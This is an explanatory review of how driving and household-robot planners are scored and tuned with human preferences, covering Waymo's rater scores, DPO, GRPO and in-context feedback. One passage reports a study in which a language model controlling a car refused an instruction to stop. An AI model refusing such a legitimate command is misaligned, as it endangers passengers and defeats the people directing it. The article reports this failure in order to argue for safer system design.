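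Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, such as hesitating. Deductions add up, and the rater may take off more when several faults occur together. The best path in every scene scored at least 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

Read literally, these rules give 8 points both to a path whose only fault is a near miss and to one that brakes needlessly and then dawdles. The written scale therefore does little to distinguish dangerous driving from annoying driving, though raters may well be stricter in practice.

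Waymo released the ratings for 479 scenes and withheld those for 1,505 test scenes to use in a competition. It asks raters to write down why they chose a frame, partly for consistency, but *WOD-E2E* doesn't report how closely raters agree. This makes it hard to know how much a small difference between two planners depends on who scored the scenes.

### Working out a Rater Feedback Score

A new plan will rarely coincide with a path that someone rated, so RFS gives it the rating of a path close by. It compares positions at only two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At each moment, a plan within a certain distance of a rated path earns that path's full rating. The permitted distance is four times as large along the direction of travel as it is sideways, and it depends on the starting speed of the rated path:

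| Starting speed | Sideways / lengthwise at 3 s | Sideways / lengthwise at 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m / 2.0 m | 0.9 m / 3.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.69 m / 2.75 m | 1.24 m / 4.95 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 m / 4.0 m | 1.8 m / 7.2 m |

Outside that region the score drops quickly. If $s$ is the path's rating, $\Delta$ the plan's distance from the path and $\tau$ the tolerance, the plan earns

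$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\; 0\right\}}$$

where "long" means lengthwise and "lat" means sideways. A plan at twice the tolerance therefore earns a tenth of the rating. RFS takes the best result among the three rated paths at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

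Suppose a rater scored these three paths for the car behind the cyclist, all starting at 5 m/s:

| Path | Rating | Position at 3 s | Position at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 10 | 15 m ahead | 25 m ahead |
| Hang back | 8 | 11 m ahead | 16 m ahead |
| Overtake now | 6 | 18 m ahead, 2 m left | 34 m ahead, 2 m left |

The planner proposes to stay in its lane and slow down, reaching 13 metres after 3 seconds and 19 metres after 5. At 3 seconds it is 2 metres short of the "follow" path. That is within the 2.75-metre tolerance, so the plan earns the full 10.

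At 5 seconds the plan is 6 metres short of the same path. Dividing 6 by the tolerance of 4.95 gives 1.21, so the score against that path is $10 \times 0.1^{0.21}$, or about 6.1. But the plan is also 3 metres from the "hang back" path, which is within tolerance and gives a score of 8. The overtaking path is too far away to matter. RFS uses the highest score, 8, so the final score is (10 + 8)/2 = 9.

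No rater saw this plan, and its score combines the ratings of two different manoeuvres. If the rater had picked a distant path instead of "hang back", the same plan would have scored (10 + 6.1)/2, or about 8.1. The choice of reference paths can therefore change a score by almost a full point when the driving stays the same.

RFS also discards some of what the rater saw. At 5 m/s, a plan can pass half a metre closer to the bicycle than the rated path and still be within tolerance. RFS doesn't score the path between the two checkpoints, a gap that Lu and colleagues close during training by checking every second.

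### Why the recorded drive scores 8.13

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives score 8.13 on the released scenes, on a scale from 4 to 10. The paper doesn't explain why the score is below 10, but Waymo's procedure suggests several reasons.

Recorded drives could average only about 8.13 for several reasons. The best path in a scene may have a rating of only 6 or 8, which caps the score of every plan for that scene. The raters chose the three reference paths from a motion model's output, so the recorded path may not be among them and must lie near one to earn that path's rating. The driver may also have done something that the raters marked down. A few bad matches are enough to lower the average. If recordings earned 9 in most scenes and the minimum of 4 in about one scene in six, they would average close to 8.13.

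Lu and colleagues call these recordings human-driven, but Waymo collected them from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so the recordings' score of 8.13 is not a purely human score. It is also not an upper limit. A planner can exceed it by producing paths closer to highly rated ones than the recorded paths were, but that does not necessarily mean the planner drives better than a person.

Waymo checked RFS by testing whether better-equipped planners scored higher. Its baseline's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as the team added training on rare scenes, more cameras and several sampled plans per scene. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test whether people would agree with RFS's scores for new plans, which would require showing those plans to raters.

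### What people notice, and what they miss

People are good at judging which manoeuvre fits a situation. In one *WOD-E2E* scene, the top-rated path follows a slow construction vehicle, and in another it edges to the right past a bus. A rule for when to stay behind a vehicle and when to go round it would be hard to write, but a rater can choose from the pictures.

The same applies to how assertive a car should be, how much space it should leave and when it should give way. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) argue in *VL-DPO* that a planner trained to imitate can predict paths accurately while neglecting to yield to pedestrians or keep safe gaps. A small error in distance can matter a great deal to a pedestrian, and a rater can weigh it accordingly.

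Raters are less able to judge jerk because they can't feel it. Waymo's criteria include sudden braking, but a rater has to infer it from how a path moves on a screen.

Rare crashes are harder still. Suppose a way of overtaking ends in a crash once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who compares 2,000 pairs of clips of this manoeuvre has only a 33% chance of seeing a crash. A safer method that crashes once in 100,000 would look the same. Comparisons can teach a planner that a close pass looks dangerous, but they can't measure how dangerous it is.

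The minimum score in RFS makes this worse. If a planner scores 8 in 99 scenes and drives into a cyclist in the hundredth, it still gets 4 for that scene, and its average is 7.96. The top two entries in Waymo's 2025 competition, both from Rowe and colleagues, were 0.08 apart, which is twice as much as that collision would lower the average.

Raters also see little of what the manoeuvre does to people outside the car. They can spot a near miss or a breach of the law, but they may not realise that a cyclist felt threatened by a pass that looks roomy from above, or that the car held up a queue of drivers outside the picture. A planner can't take account of these people's preferences if nobody records them, though whether those preferences should count is a separate question.

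Waymo's raters work from recordings, so they have to guess how other road users would have responded to a different manoeuvre. Hindsight can also mislead them, because a tight pass of a cyclist may look harmless to a rater who can see that the cyclist never wobbled. The planner would have had to choose that pass without this information.

### Do people judge the decision or the result?

The usual reward model assumes that people add up the good and bad things in each clip and prefer the higher total. Knox and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people may instead judge the quality of the decisions. Their model uses regret, which is how much worse a stretch of behaviour is than the best possible from its starting point. They found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

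Suppose, for example, that reward is distance covered. In clip A, a car follows the cyclist because of oncoming traffic and covers 25 metres, the most it safely could. In clip B, a car drives slowly along an empty road and covers 30 metres when it could have covered 70. B has the higher summed reward, 30 to 25. But regret is 0 for A and 40 for B, so a person who judges decisions will prefer A. If a reward model were fitted on the assumption that people compare summed reward, this choice would count as evidence that the person dislikes progress.

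Starting both clips from the same scene, as Waymo does, removes part of the problem because the best possible result is then the same for both. The rest of the problem concerns where each clip ends. When outcomes are predictable, regret can be written as

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward obtainable from that point on. A person who judges decisions will give credit for dropping back from the cyclist if it leaves the car better placed to pass. A model that adds up only the reward within the clip will attribute the credit to something else, such as a liking for low speed.

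### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later rode in it as passengers. They rode through four traffic situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

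On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, as measured by features such as following distance and speed in turns. They also tended to choose the style they believed was theirs (a correlation of 0.86), but that belief had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they actually drove. A passenger who asks for a car that drives "like me" may therefore want one that drives more defensively than they do.

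The preference depended on the situation and was statistically clear in two of the four: changing lanes while another car approached fast from behind, and stopping at a light before a left turn. When a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, participants on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own. One participant complained that the car left too much room when it was replaying that participant's own driving.

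The study is modest evidence for a general rule. Its main statistical test pooled about 60 preferences from 15 people. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the reported p-value of 0.012 probably overstates the certainty. The simulator didn't move, and participants could only choose among four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

Passengers' ratings can also depend on the personality they perceive in the car. The University of Michigan School of Information describes research in which riders gave safety scores 8.9% to 13.8% higher when they believed the car had a trait such as agreeableness. A low safety rating may therefore reflect a gap that seemed too small, or the rider's impression of the car's personality.

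The results from Basu and colleagues may also conflict with Waymo's scoring rules. The rules take a point off for overly conservative braking, so a trained rater would mark down a car that many of the students might have liked.

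## How is a planner that writes its plan in words fitted to a user?

Waymo's raters apply one set of scoring rules to everyone, but people who ride in a car or live with a robot want different things from it. Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM-Personalize* that one household may want its coffee mugs on the dining table, while another may want them in a kitchen cabinet.

If a planner outputs words or code, engineers can fit it to such a preference by training the language model, which changes its weights (the numbers inside the network). They can also leave the weights unchanged and add the preference to the text the model reads before it plans.

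### Training a robot to put things where people want them

Han and colleagues used Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot explores a house and moves misplaced objects to better places. Their planner, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads a description of the rooms, furniture and objects found so far, and writes steps such as "go to pan 1" and "pick up pan 1". A ready-made controller carries out at most the first ten steps, and then the planner writes a new list.

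The team first fine-tuned the language model to imitate example plans written by a program given the correct place for each object. These plans send the robot round every room and then have it move one misplaced object at a time.

Moving one object per plan makes the next stage easier because each plan needs only one label. If a plan put a mug in the right place and a towel in the wrong one, training on it would teach the mistake along with the success.

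The planner then goes through rounds of self-training:

1. The planner attempts 20 training tasks, five times each, and software records every prompt, plan and result.
2. The simulator gives a plan +1 for putting an object in a correct place, −1 for removing an object from a correct place, and 0 otherwise.
3. The team keeps only the plans that earned +1 and fine-tunes the planner on them.
4. The updated planner starts the next round.

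The simulator looks up the correct places in a dataset that the makers of Housekeep collected from human annotators. People therefore judged where objects belong, but nobody judged the planner's plans. The method has no reward model and no explicit penalty for drifting from a reference policy, and it discards bad plans instead of making them less likely. That makes it a simpler relative of RLHF. (Other text planners learn from task success or formal checks of the plan, with no human preference involved.)

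Han and colleagues give two reasons for not using DPO. It needs a good and a bad plan for the same prompt, which their dataset doesn't have. It also needs a custom loss and access to the model's gradients, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer. The team could probably have made pairs by sampling several plans per prompt and looking up each placement, but they still would have lacked the custom loss and gradient access.

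The success rate is the increase in correctly placed objects divided by the number misplaced at the start. In one test, the robot began with two objects in correct places and five misplaced, and ended with six in correct places, so it scored (6 − 2)/5 = 80%. A robot that makes the house worse gets a negative score. The team compared its planner with three earlier methods, SayCan, SayPlan and LLM-Planner, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo without this training. These are the average success rates on test tasks:

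| Planner | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0.0% | −10.6% | −8.0% | 0.0% |
| SayPlan | −5.0% | −1.6% | −13.0% | −12.3% |
| LLM-Planner (the starting point) | −3.6% | −9.8% | −4.0% | −30.2% |
| After imitation | 17.6% | 12.6% | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| After one round of self-training | 25.8% | 21.7% | 41.4% | 10.2% |
| After two rounds | 29.6% | 25.2% | 43.3% | 20.4% |

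Training clearly helped, although the final planner still fixed fewer than half of the misplaced objects. In Scene 4, self-training raised the score on training tasks but lowered it on test tasks, a sign of overfitting. (The paper's text attributes this to Scene 3, but its results table shows it in Scene 4.)

The comparison also favors the trained planner. The three earlier methods had no information about where the annotators wanted things, and they often moved objects that were already in the right place. Imitation also fixed basic errors, such as plans that gave only part of an object's name, so some of the gain is unrelated to preferences.

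The result probably doesn't show personalisation. A planner trained in Scene 4 scored 42.4% in Scene 3, almost the same as one trained in Scene 3, so much of what it learned applies to more than one house. Testing personalisation would require training separate planners for people with opposite habits, which Han and colleagues did not do.

### Preference pairs for a language model that drives

*PrefDrive* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to a driving language model in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their group, Tsukada Lab at the University of Tokyo, explains that each training example pairs a "chosen" action with a "rejected" one for the same situation. The dataset has 74,040 sequences, and training used a single consumer graphics card.

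The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the construction of such pairs the central design choice in this kind of training. The *PrefDrive* abstract describes the sequences as "carefully annotated with driving preferences" but doesn't identify the annotators.

The laboratory's later paper, *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about where its preferences came from. The chosen actions came from the simulator's own expert driver, and the group used rules to alter each one into two or three rejected actions, for example by steering wrongly in a turn or ignoring a red light. The preferences in this dataset of 51,124 samples are therefore comparisons generated by rules. This doesn't establish how the group made the earlier 74,040 sequences,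 but it is a reason not to assume that people judged them.

*PrefDrive* reports 28.1% fewer traffic-light violations, 8.5% better route completion and 63.5% fewer collisions with roadside structures. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues later published a table in which the row for plain DPO has the same percentages. In that table, the navigation score rises from 59.10 to 64.15, so the 8.5% is a gain of about five points. Deviation from the route got slightly worse, from 1.32 to 1.36. The improvements are in competence and rule-following, and they don't show that the car suits any particular user.

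*Multi-PrefDrive* (2025) extended the dataset to 148,080 sequences with several rejected actions for each chosen one. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices from whatever remains. Suppose stopping at a red light has a reward of 2, slowing without stopping 1, and driving through 0. The probability of that ranking is

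$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$$

A planner trained on rankings can learn that driving through is worse than slowing down, which it can't learn from a pair that shows only that stopping is better than one of them. In one CARLA town, the planner's overall score was 53.00 before either kind of training, 56.12 after plain DPO, which uses pairs, and 58.85 after training on rankings.

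DPO can shift probability to plans that nobody compared, so even the action the rater preferred can become less likely during training. In the cyclist example, the rater preferred waiting to following. If training cuts the probability of waiting from 30% to 20% and that of following from 60% to 10%, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the planner now waits less often. The 2026 paper addresses this problem too.

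The remedy is to add a small amount of the imitation loss on the chosen action. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, the driving score rose from 55.87 to 58.26. A weight of 1.0 gave 53.79, about the same as imitation alone. The tests covered 12 routes, five times each, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Changing the text that the model reads may help at least as much. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced separate messages such as "Turn left" and "Pedestrians ahead" with a single instruction to turn left but yield to the pedestrian 12 metres away. The driving score rose by 31.1% with the original model and by 24.5% with a preference-trained version. However, the original model improved on only five of the 16 routes and did worse on seven, so its average gain came from large improvements on a few routes.

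### Changing what the model reads

Some methods store a user's feedback as text or code and show it to the language model the next time it plans. These methods are not RLHF because they don't train a reward model or change the planner's weights.

*Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write driving programs for CARLA and improves them with drivers' feedback. The system saves the best programs and retrieves relevant ones when writing new ones. With 50 saved pieces of code, it matched the driving performance of planners trained with extensive reinforcement learning. That is impressively little data, but the result doesn't establish that the drivers got the style they wanted.

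*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* introduced Talk2Drive, a system that lets users control a real car with spoken commands. Software transcribes each command, and a language model turns it into a short script that operates the vehicle. A memory module keeps a history so that the system can adapt to each user over time.

*LLM4AD* (2024) reports that Talk2Drive reduced the rate at which drivers took over from the car by at least 56.3% in every driving scenario. The rate was between 0.14 and 0.29 without the memory module and as low as 0.07 with it. This is better evidence of personalisation than a simulator score, because the people in the car decided when to intervene. But a ride without a takeover is only weak evidence of approval, especially if the driver has just asked for that driving style.

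A successor, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024), runs a model inside a Lexus and tests three levels of command, from explicit orders to remarks with an implied meaning.

Newer language models don't automatically make these systems safer. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran the Talk2Drive software with four models and 30 spoken commands, with its memory switched off. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, which is too slow to control a moving car. Feakins and colleagues present these as possible failures and don't estimate how often they would happen.

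*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces in-context learning from human feedback (ICLHF) for household robots. A user can tell the robot what was wrong or simply move an object after the robot has put it down. GPT-3.5 Turbo infers a preference from this feedback, such as "lay things flat instead of stacking them", and the system adds it to later prompts. When the saved preferences no longer fit in the prompt, the model condenses them into more general ones. The robot also receives feedback about physical failures, such as trying to put something into a closed container.

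The team tested the planner on tidying tables, with and without in-context learning. With plain boxes and cylinders, in-context learning raised the score for applying a preference to a new scene from 66.7 to 85.5. With everyday objects, it raised the score only from 89.0 to 93.3, perhaps because the language model could already predict how people usually arrange such things. A real robot arm also applied a stated preference to a new table. The researchers chose the preferences themselves, so the study doesn't show how well the system handles a user whose preferences are vague or keep changing.

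### Training compared with remembered instructions

| | Training the weights | Remembering instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 10 example tasks and 100 practice runs per round for each scene in the work of Han and colleagues; 74,040 sequences for *PrefDrive* | One remark or correction, or 50 saved programs in the work of Ma and colleagues |
| Speed of adaptation | After another training run | At the next plan |
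| Persistence | Affects every plan, but engineers must repeat the training if they replace the model | Lasts until someone deletes it or the system condenses it, and can move to a new model |
| Ease of undoing | Retrain, or restore an older copy and lose everything learned since | Delete or edit the entry |

Saved instructions suit individual tastes better than training on comparisons does, because few users will make the thousands of comparisons needed. Li, Jiao and colleagues argue that such training needs so many labels that it ends up capturing shared preferences. A user can also read and correct a saved instruction, which isn't possible with a model's weights.

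A saved instruction works only if the model understands it and follows it every time. Instructions can conflict, as "leave more room" and "don't dawdle" do behind a cyclist, and a new model may interpret them differently than the old one did. Training is better than saved instructions at improving general skill, including skill at following instructions. A sensible arrangement would therefore train one planner on many people's judgements and keep each person's wishes in an editable memory.

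*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that learns a vector for each driver from recorded driving and also accepts spoken-style instructions for the current trip. Switching users changes only the vector. In user studies, people could recognise the drivers' styles. But people may not want a car to drive as they do, since participants in the study by Basu and colleagues generally preferred a more defensive style than their own.

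### Turning "I'm late" into settings

Suppose a passenger says "I'm late" on a dry road with a limit of 50 km/h. The language model proposes new settings, and ordinary software checks them against limits that the model can't change. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Setting | Usual value | Model's proposal | Fixed limit | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 45 km/h | 58 km/h | At most 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
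| Gap to the car ahead | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | At least 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Clearance when passing a cyclist | 1.8 m | 1.2 m | At least 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

The limits prevent the worst settings, but the settings they allow can still be poor choices. Over 10 km of clear road, driving at 50 km/h instead of 45 saves 80 seconds. Shortening the gap to the car ahead gets the passenger there only 0.7 seconds sooner, because the car is still stuck behind the same vehicle. A better response would raise the speed and leave both gaps unchanged. Human feedback could help, because people could compare responses to "I'm late" and engineers could train the model on those choices.

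The fixed limits should also depend on the conditions, since 50 km/h may be far too fast in fog. In a related approach, *PADriver* estimates the danger of a possible action and weighs it against the user's personal prompt. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly separates the training reward for the core driving task from those for adjustable qualities such as comfort and speed. The passenger's hurry shouldn't reduce the minimum clearance, because the cyclist never agreed to a closer pass. Some conflicts between users and other people are harder to resolve.

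Writing the limits into the prompt would give weaker protection, because the same model that proposed 58 km/h would then have to reject it. A command to stop should also bypass the language model, given the refusal and delays that Feakins and colleagues found.

Finally, the system has to decide how long to apply a request. "I'm late" applies to one trip, while "I get carsick" probably applies to all of them. If the memory module saves both as lasting preferences, the passenger will get a hurried ride the next day too. The car could avoid this by restoring the usual settings at the end of each trip and asking the passenger before it saves a lasting change.

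## How is a planner that outputs trajectories trained on driving preferences?

A user can tell a planner that reads text to "leave more room". A trajectory planner may output only positions and times, so engineers have to build the preference into the network that generates them. Two research groups, both including the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, have done this with reinforcement learning. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, which shifts a planner towards a chosen driving style. DIAL, by Lu and colleagues, trains a planner on scores from Waymo's raters.

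TrajHF's planner is a diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into a path. It uses camera images and laser scans as input and contains no language model. DIAL, by contrast, builds on a vision-language-action model, MindVLA-U1, which generates paths with a flow head. The training problem is nearly the same for both, because a diffusion or flow head doesn't output the probability of a finished path.

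### Turning noise removal into a series of decisions

PPO and GRPO can still work if each step between the noise and the finished path has a probability.

TrajHF's planner takes ten steps. Write $x_{10}$ for the random starting path, $x_0$ for the finished one and $c$ for the scene. At each step the network predicts a slightly cleaner path $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds a random nudge of typical size $\sigma_t$. The next path therefore has a normal distribution around the prediction:

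$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\;\sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

Reinforcement learning can treat every step as a decision. The planner's situation is the scene plus the current noisy path, its action is the next path, and the only reward comes after the last step. The log-probability of the whole series is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

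Suppose the network predicts that a waypoint should lie 1.0 metre left of the lane's centre, a nudge moves it to 1.2 metres, and the finished path earns an above-average reward. Training then moves the prediction towards 1.2 metres. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.2 metres and the new prediction is 1.1 metres, the sampled value of 1.2 metres becomes about 1.45 times as probable as before.

Lu and colleagues apply PPO's limit on each update to the whole series of steps, with the common value of 0.2. Small changes to the network therefore add up quickly. If ten steps each become 2% more probable, the series becomes 22% more probable, which is already past the 20% beyond which a further increase brings no benefit.

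A flow head normally gives the same path whenever the scene and starting noise are the same, so Lu and colleagues have to add random nudges.

The kind of noise also matters. Shifting a waypoint by one metre is a modest change if it is 32 metres ahead of the car, but far too large if it is half a metre ahead. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), which trains another diffusion planner, uses multiplicative noise, so the shift grows with the waypoint's distance. Stretching a path by 5% moves the near waypoint by 2.5 centimetres and the far one by 1.6 metres, and the path still looks drivable.

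### TrajHF uses takeovers to find the right scenes

Most driving reveals little about a driver's style. Aggressive and cautious drivers behave much the same on an empty road, but they differ when, for example, passing someone means using the oncoming lane. TrajHF first relied on people to search for such scenes by hand, which was too slow, and then used takeovers, moments when a human driver takes control from the automated system, to find them.

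The team kept the takeovers related to driving style and sorted them into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". Engineers can use these classes to write rules or train models that find similar scenes in a much larger collection of recordings. Software then picks the frame in which the driver starts to change speed or direction, so that the label isn't placed before the manoeuvre begins or when it is already under way. People check a random sample of the results.

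Searching for takeovers is a sensible use of an ambiguous signal, because a takeover at least shows where a driver cared which trajectory the car followed. But the search selects for drivers who care enough to grab the wheel, and misses those who were content to stay behind a cyclist.

The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips and 78,041 frames, all labelled for one style, aggressive driving. For comparison, the largest set used to train the planner by imitation had 487,812 clips. (These and the following figures are from the paper's first version, which the team published in March 2025 under another title.)

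### The reward is closeness to a human path

TrajHF's reward measures how close a generated path comes to the one a human driver took in a scene labelled aggressive. It gives equal weight to the average distance between the two paths and the distance between their endpoints. People's judgements affect training through the scenes they choose and label beforehand, not through a reward model fitted to their comparisons.

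Distance from the human driver's path is quick to compute for any number of sampled paths, but it is a rough measure of driving style. For example, if the driver pulled out to pass a cyclist, they might be 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left after four seconds. A plan that pulls out more gently ends 24 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, 6 metres from the driver's position. A plan that stays in the lane and tailgates the cyclist ends 26 metres ahead, about 4.5 metres from the driver's position. The tailgating plan therefore scores better on final distance, even though the gentler plan pulls out to pass, as the driver did.

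The team writes that distance measures don't reflect whether a plan overtakes, and gives that as its reason for having people judge the finished planner. It is odd, then, that the team uses the same measure for training. The reward probably still works on average, because across many scenes the paths that overtake tend to lie closer to the path of a driver who overtook.

TrajHF feeds this reward into GRPO and adds a behaviour-cloning term to the loss:

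$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The paths in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ come from a frozen copy of the original planner rather than from human driving, so this term trains the planner to keep producing the paths it produced before.

Like the usual RLHF penalty, the behaviour-cloning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ discourages drift from the reference policy, but it measures that drift in the opposite direction. Apart from a constant, it equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas standard RLHF uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For example, a reference policy might follow the cyclist 60% of the time, wait 30% and overtake 10%. If training turns it into a planner that always follows, the standard penalty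 is only $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$. The behaviour-cloning loss grows without limit as the probability of waiting goes to zero, because the reference policy waits 30% of the time. In theory, the term should therefore be good at preserving variety.

### Five annotators judge the style

To test the result, the team hand-picked 199 of its 317 test clips. Five professional annotators saw two paths for the same scene, one from the original planner and one from a tuned version, without knowing which was which. They picked the path that better met the style requirement or declared a tie.

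The annotators rated the planner tuned with reinforcement learning better than or equal to the original in 75.2% of cases. For a version given supervised tuning (more imitation training on the same aggressive clips), the figure was 65.3%.

Counting ties as successes inflates both numbers, because a tuned planner identical to the original would score 100%. Annotators preferred the original planner to the one trained by reinforcement learning in 24.8% of cases, and to the one trained by supervised tuning in 34.7%. If half of the judgements were ties, the planner trained by reinforcement learning would have won about as often as it lost. The choice of clips also favoured the tuned planners, since the team picked those in which the original planner had strayed furthest from the desired style.

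The comparison between reinforcement learning and further imitation is more convincing, because both used the same clips, annotators and original planner. Reinforcement learning changed the driving style more reliably.

But the annotators were asked about aggressiveness, not about which path was better driving or which they would want as a passenger. In one of the team's examples, people and a parked vehicle are in the car's lane, and another car is coming the other way. The original planner stays behind them, while the tuned one moves into the oncoming lane to get past. An annotator could correctly mark the tuned planner's path as more aggressive while strongly disapproving of it.

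### Tuning leaves fewer kinds of plan

The planner also became less varied. These are the results on the clips with style labels, where distances are to the human driver's path:

| Planner | Average distance over all samples | Distance of the closest sample | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.360 |
| Supervised tuning | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.392 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.255 |
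| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.360 |

With a small behaviour-cloning weight, reinforcement learning brought the sampled paths closer to the human path on average, but the closest sample was further away than before. The samples had bunched together in roughly the right place, which lowers the average distance but leaves no outlier to match an unusual driver.

The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. With α at 0.1, the planner kept all of its original diversity and still made 85% of the improvement in average distance. The version that annotators judged used 0.001, and the paper reports no human judgements for 0.1. So the loss of diversity in the headline result looks like a consequence of that setting, and preference training doesn't have to reduce diversity that much.

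On ordinary driving, the planner's average distance also improved, from 1.04 to 0.91, even though the tuning used only aggressive clips. The team interprets this as good generalisation. Bunching could explain some of this improvement, since pulling in stray samples lowers the average whatever their style. The closest sample's distance also worsened, from 0.37 to 0.58.

Because the car drives only one path, this may not matter much if it is locked to a single style. It does matter when another module chooses among the samples, or when engineers want to train the planner further, because GRPO can only learn from differences between the plans in a group.

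TrajHF's best-known result is its reported PDMS of 94.0 on the NAVSIM benchmark, ahead of 91.3 for the best rival in its table. To get this score, the planner generated 100 candidate paths per scene and kept one. It had not trained on any of Li Auto's recordings, including the aggressive clips, so the score is evidence about the base model and the selection step.

Li, Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the method maintains safety and feasibility constraints. For the aggressive planner, they report distances, diversity and annotators' choices, but no collision rate. They call their NAVSIM figures closed-loop metrics, but NAVSIM doesn't model how other road users react, as a Carnegie Mellon University project page confirms. Even a NAVSIM score for the aggressive planner therefore wouldn't show what happens when an oncoming driver sees it pull out.

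### Sixteen ways to follow a cyclist

Lu and colleagues set out to solve the problem of bunched samples. The Rater Feedback Score they train on makes this problem worse because it is flat near each rated path. Sixteen slightly different ways of following the cyclist will often all lie within tolerance of the "follow" path and get identical rewards, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

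To make the samples differ, DIAL gives the flow head one of eight intents: cruise, change lane left or right, turn left or right, make a U-turn, accelerate, or decelerate. Hand-written rules label each recorded drive with an intent based on its displacement, change of heading, sideways shift and change of speed.

During imitation training, Lu and colleagues sometimes replace the label with a blank, so the network learns to generate paths both with and without an intent. When sampling, they combine the two predictions, a technique called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, with $v_c$ for the prediction given the intent and $v_\varnothing$ for the prediction without it, the combination is

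$$v=v_\varnothing+w\,(v_c-v_\varnothing)$$

A value of $w$ above 1 exaggerates whatever difference the intent makes. (These $v$ are directions in which to push the noisy path. They aren't speeds of the car.)

For reinforcement learning, each group contains two paths for each of the eight intents. With just one path per intent in the cyclist scene, the ordinary Rater Feedback Scores are 10 for cruising behind the cyclist, 9 for slowing down and 6 for changing lane to overtake. The other five paths don't resemble any path the raters picked, so they get the minimum score of 4. The scores now differ enough for the planner to learn from them, with GRPO advantages of about +1.9, +1.4 and +0.2 for the first three paths and −0.7 for each of the rest.

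A mediocre path can earn a positive advantage when many of the other paths in its group are bad. In the example, overtaking has the lowest score of the three paths that the raters chose, but its advantage is still positive because absurd options such as a U-turn lower the group's average.

During driving, a small classifier picks one intent based on the scene, and the flow head generates one path for it. The GRPO loss adjusts the paths the head generates for a given intent, but it has no term for which intent the classifier should pick. Training therefore teaches the planner how to cruise or change lanes well, but much less directly when to do either.

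### How much did DIAL improve?

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated sequences and tested on 100 others. On those 100, the score rose from about 7.7 to 8.21. (The paper gives the starting score as both 7.681 and 7.696.) They ran the same training with groups that used only one intent per scene, again with sixteen samples:

| How the intent for a group was chosen | Highest score on the 100 test sequences |
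|---|---|
| All eight intents, two samples each | 8.21 |
| One at random | 7.99 |
| The one the classifier predicts | 7.86 |
| The one that matches the recorded drive | 7.78 |
| The one that matches the top-rated path | 7.73 |

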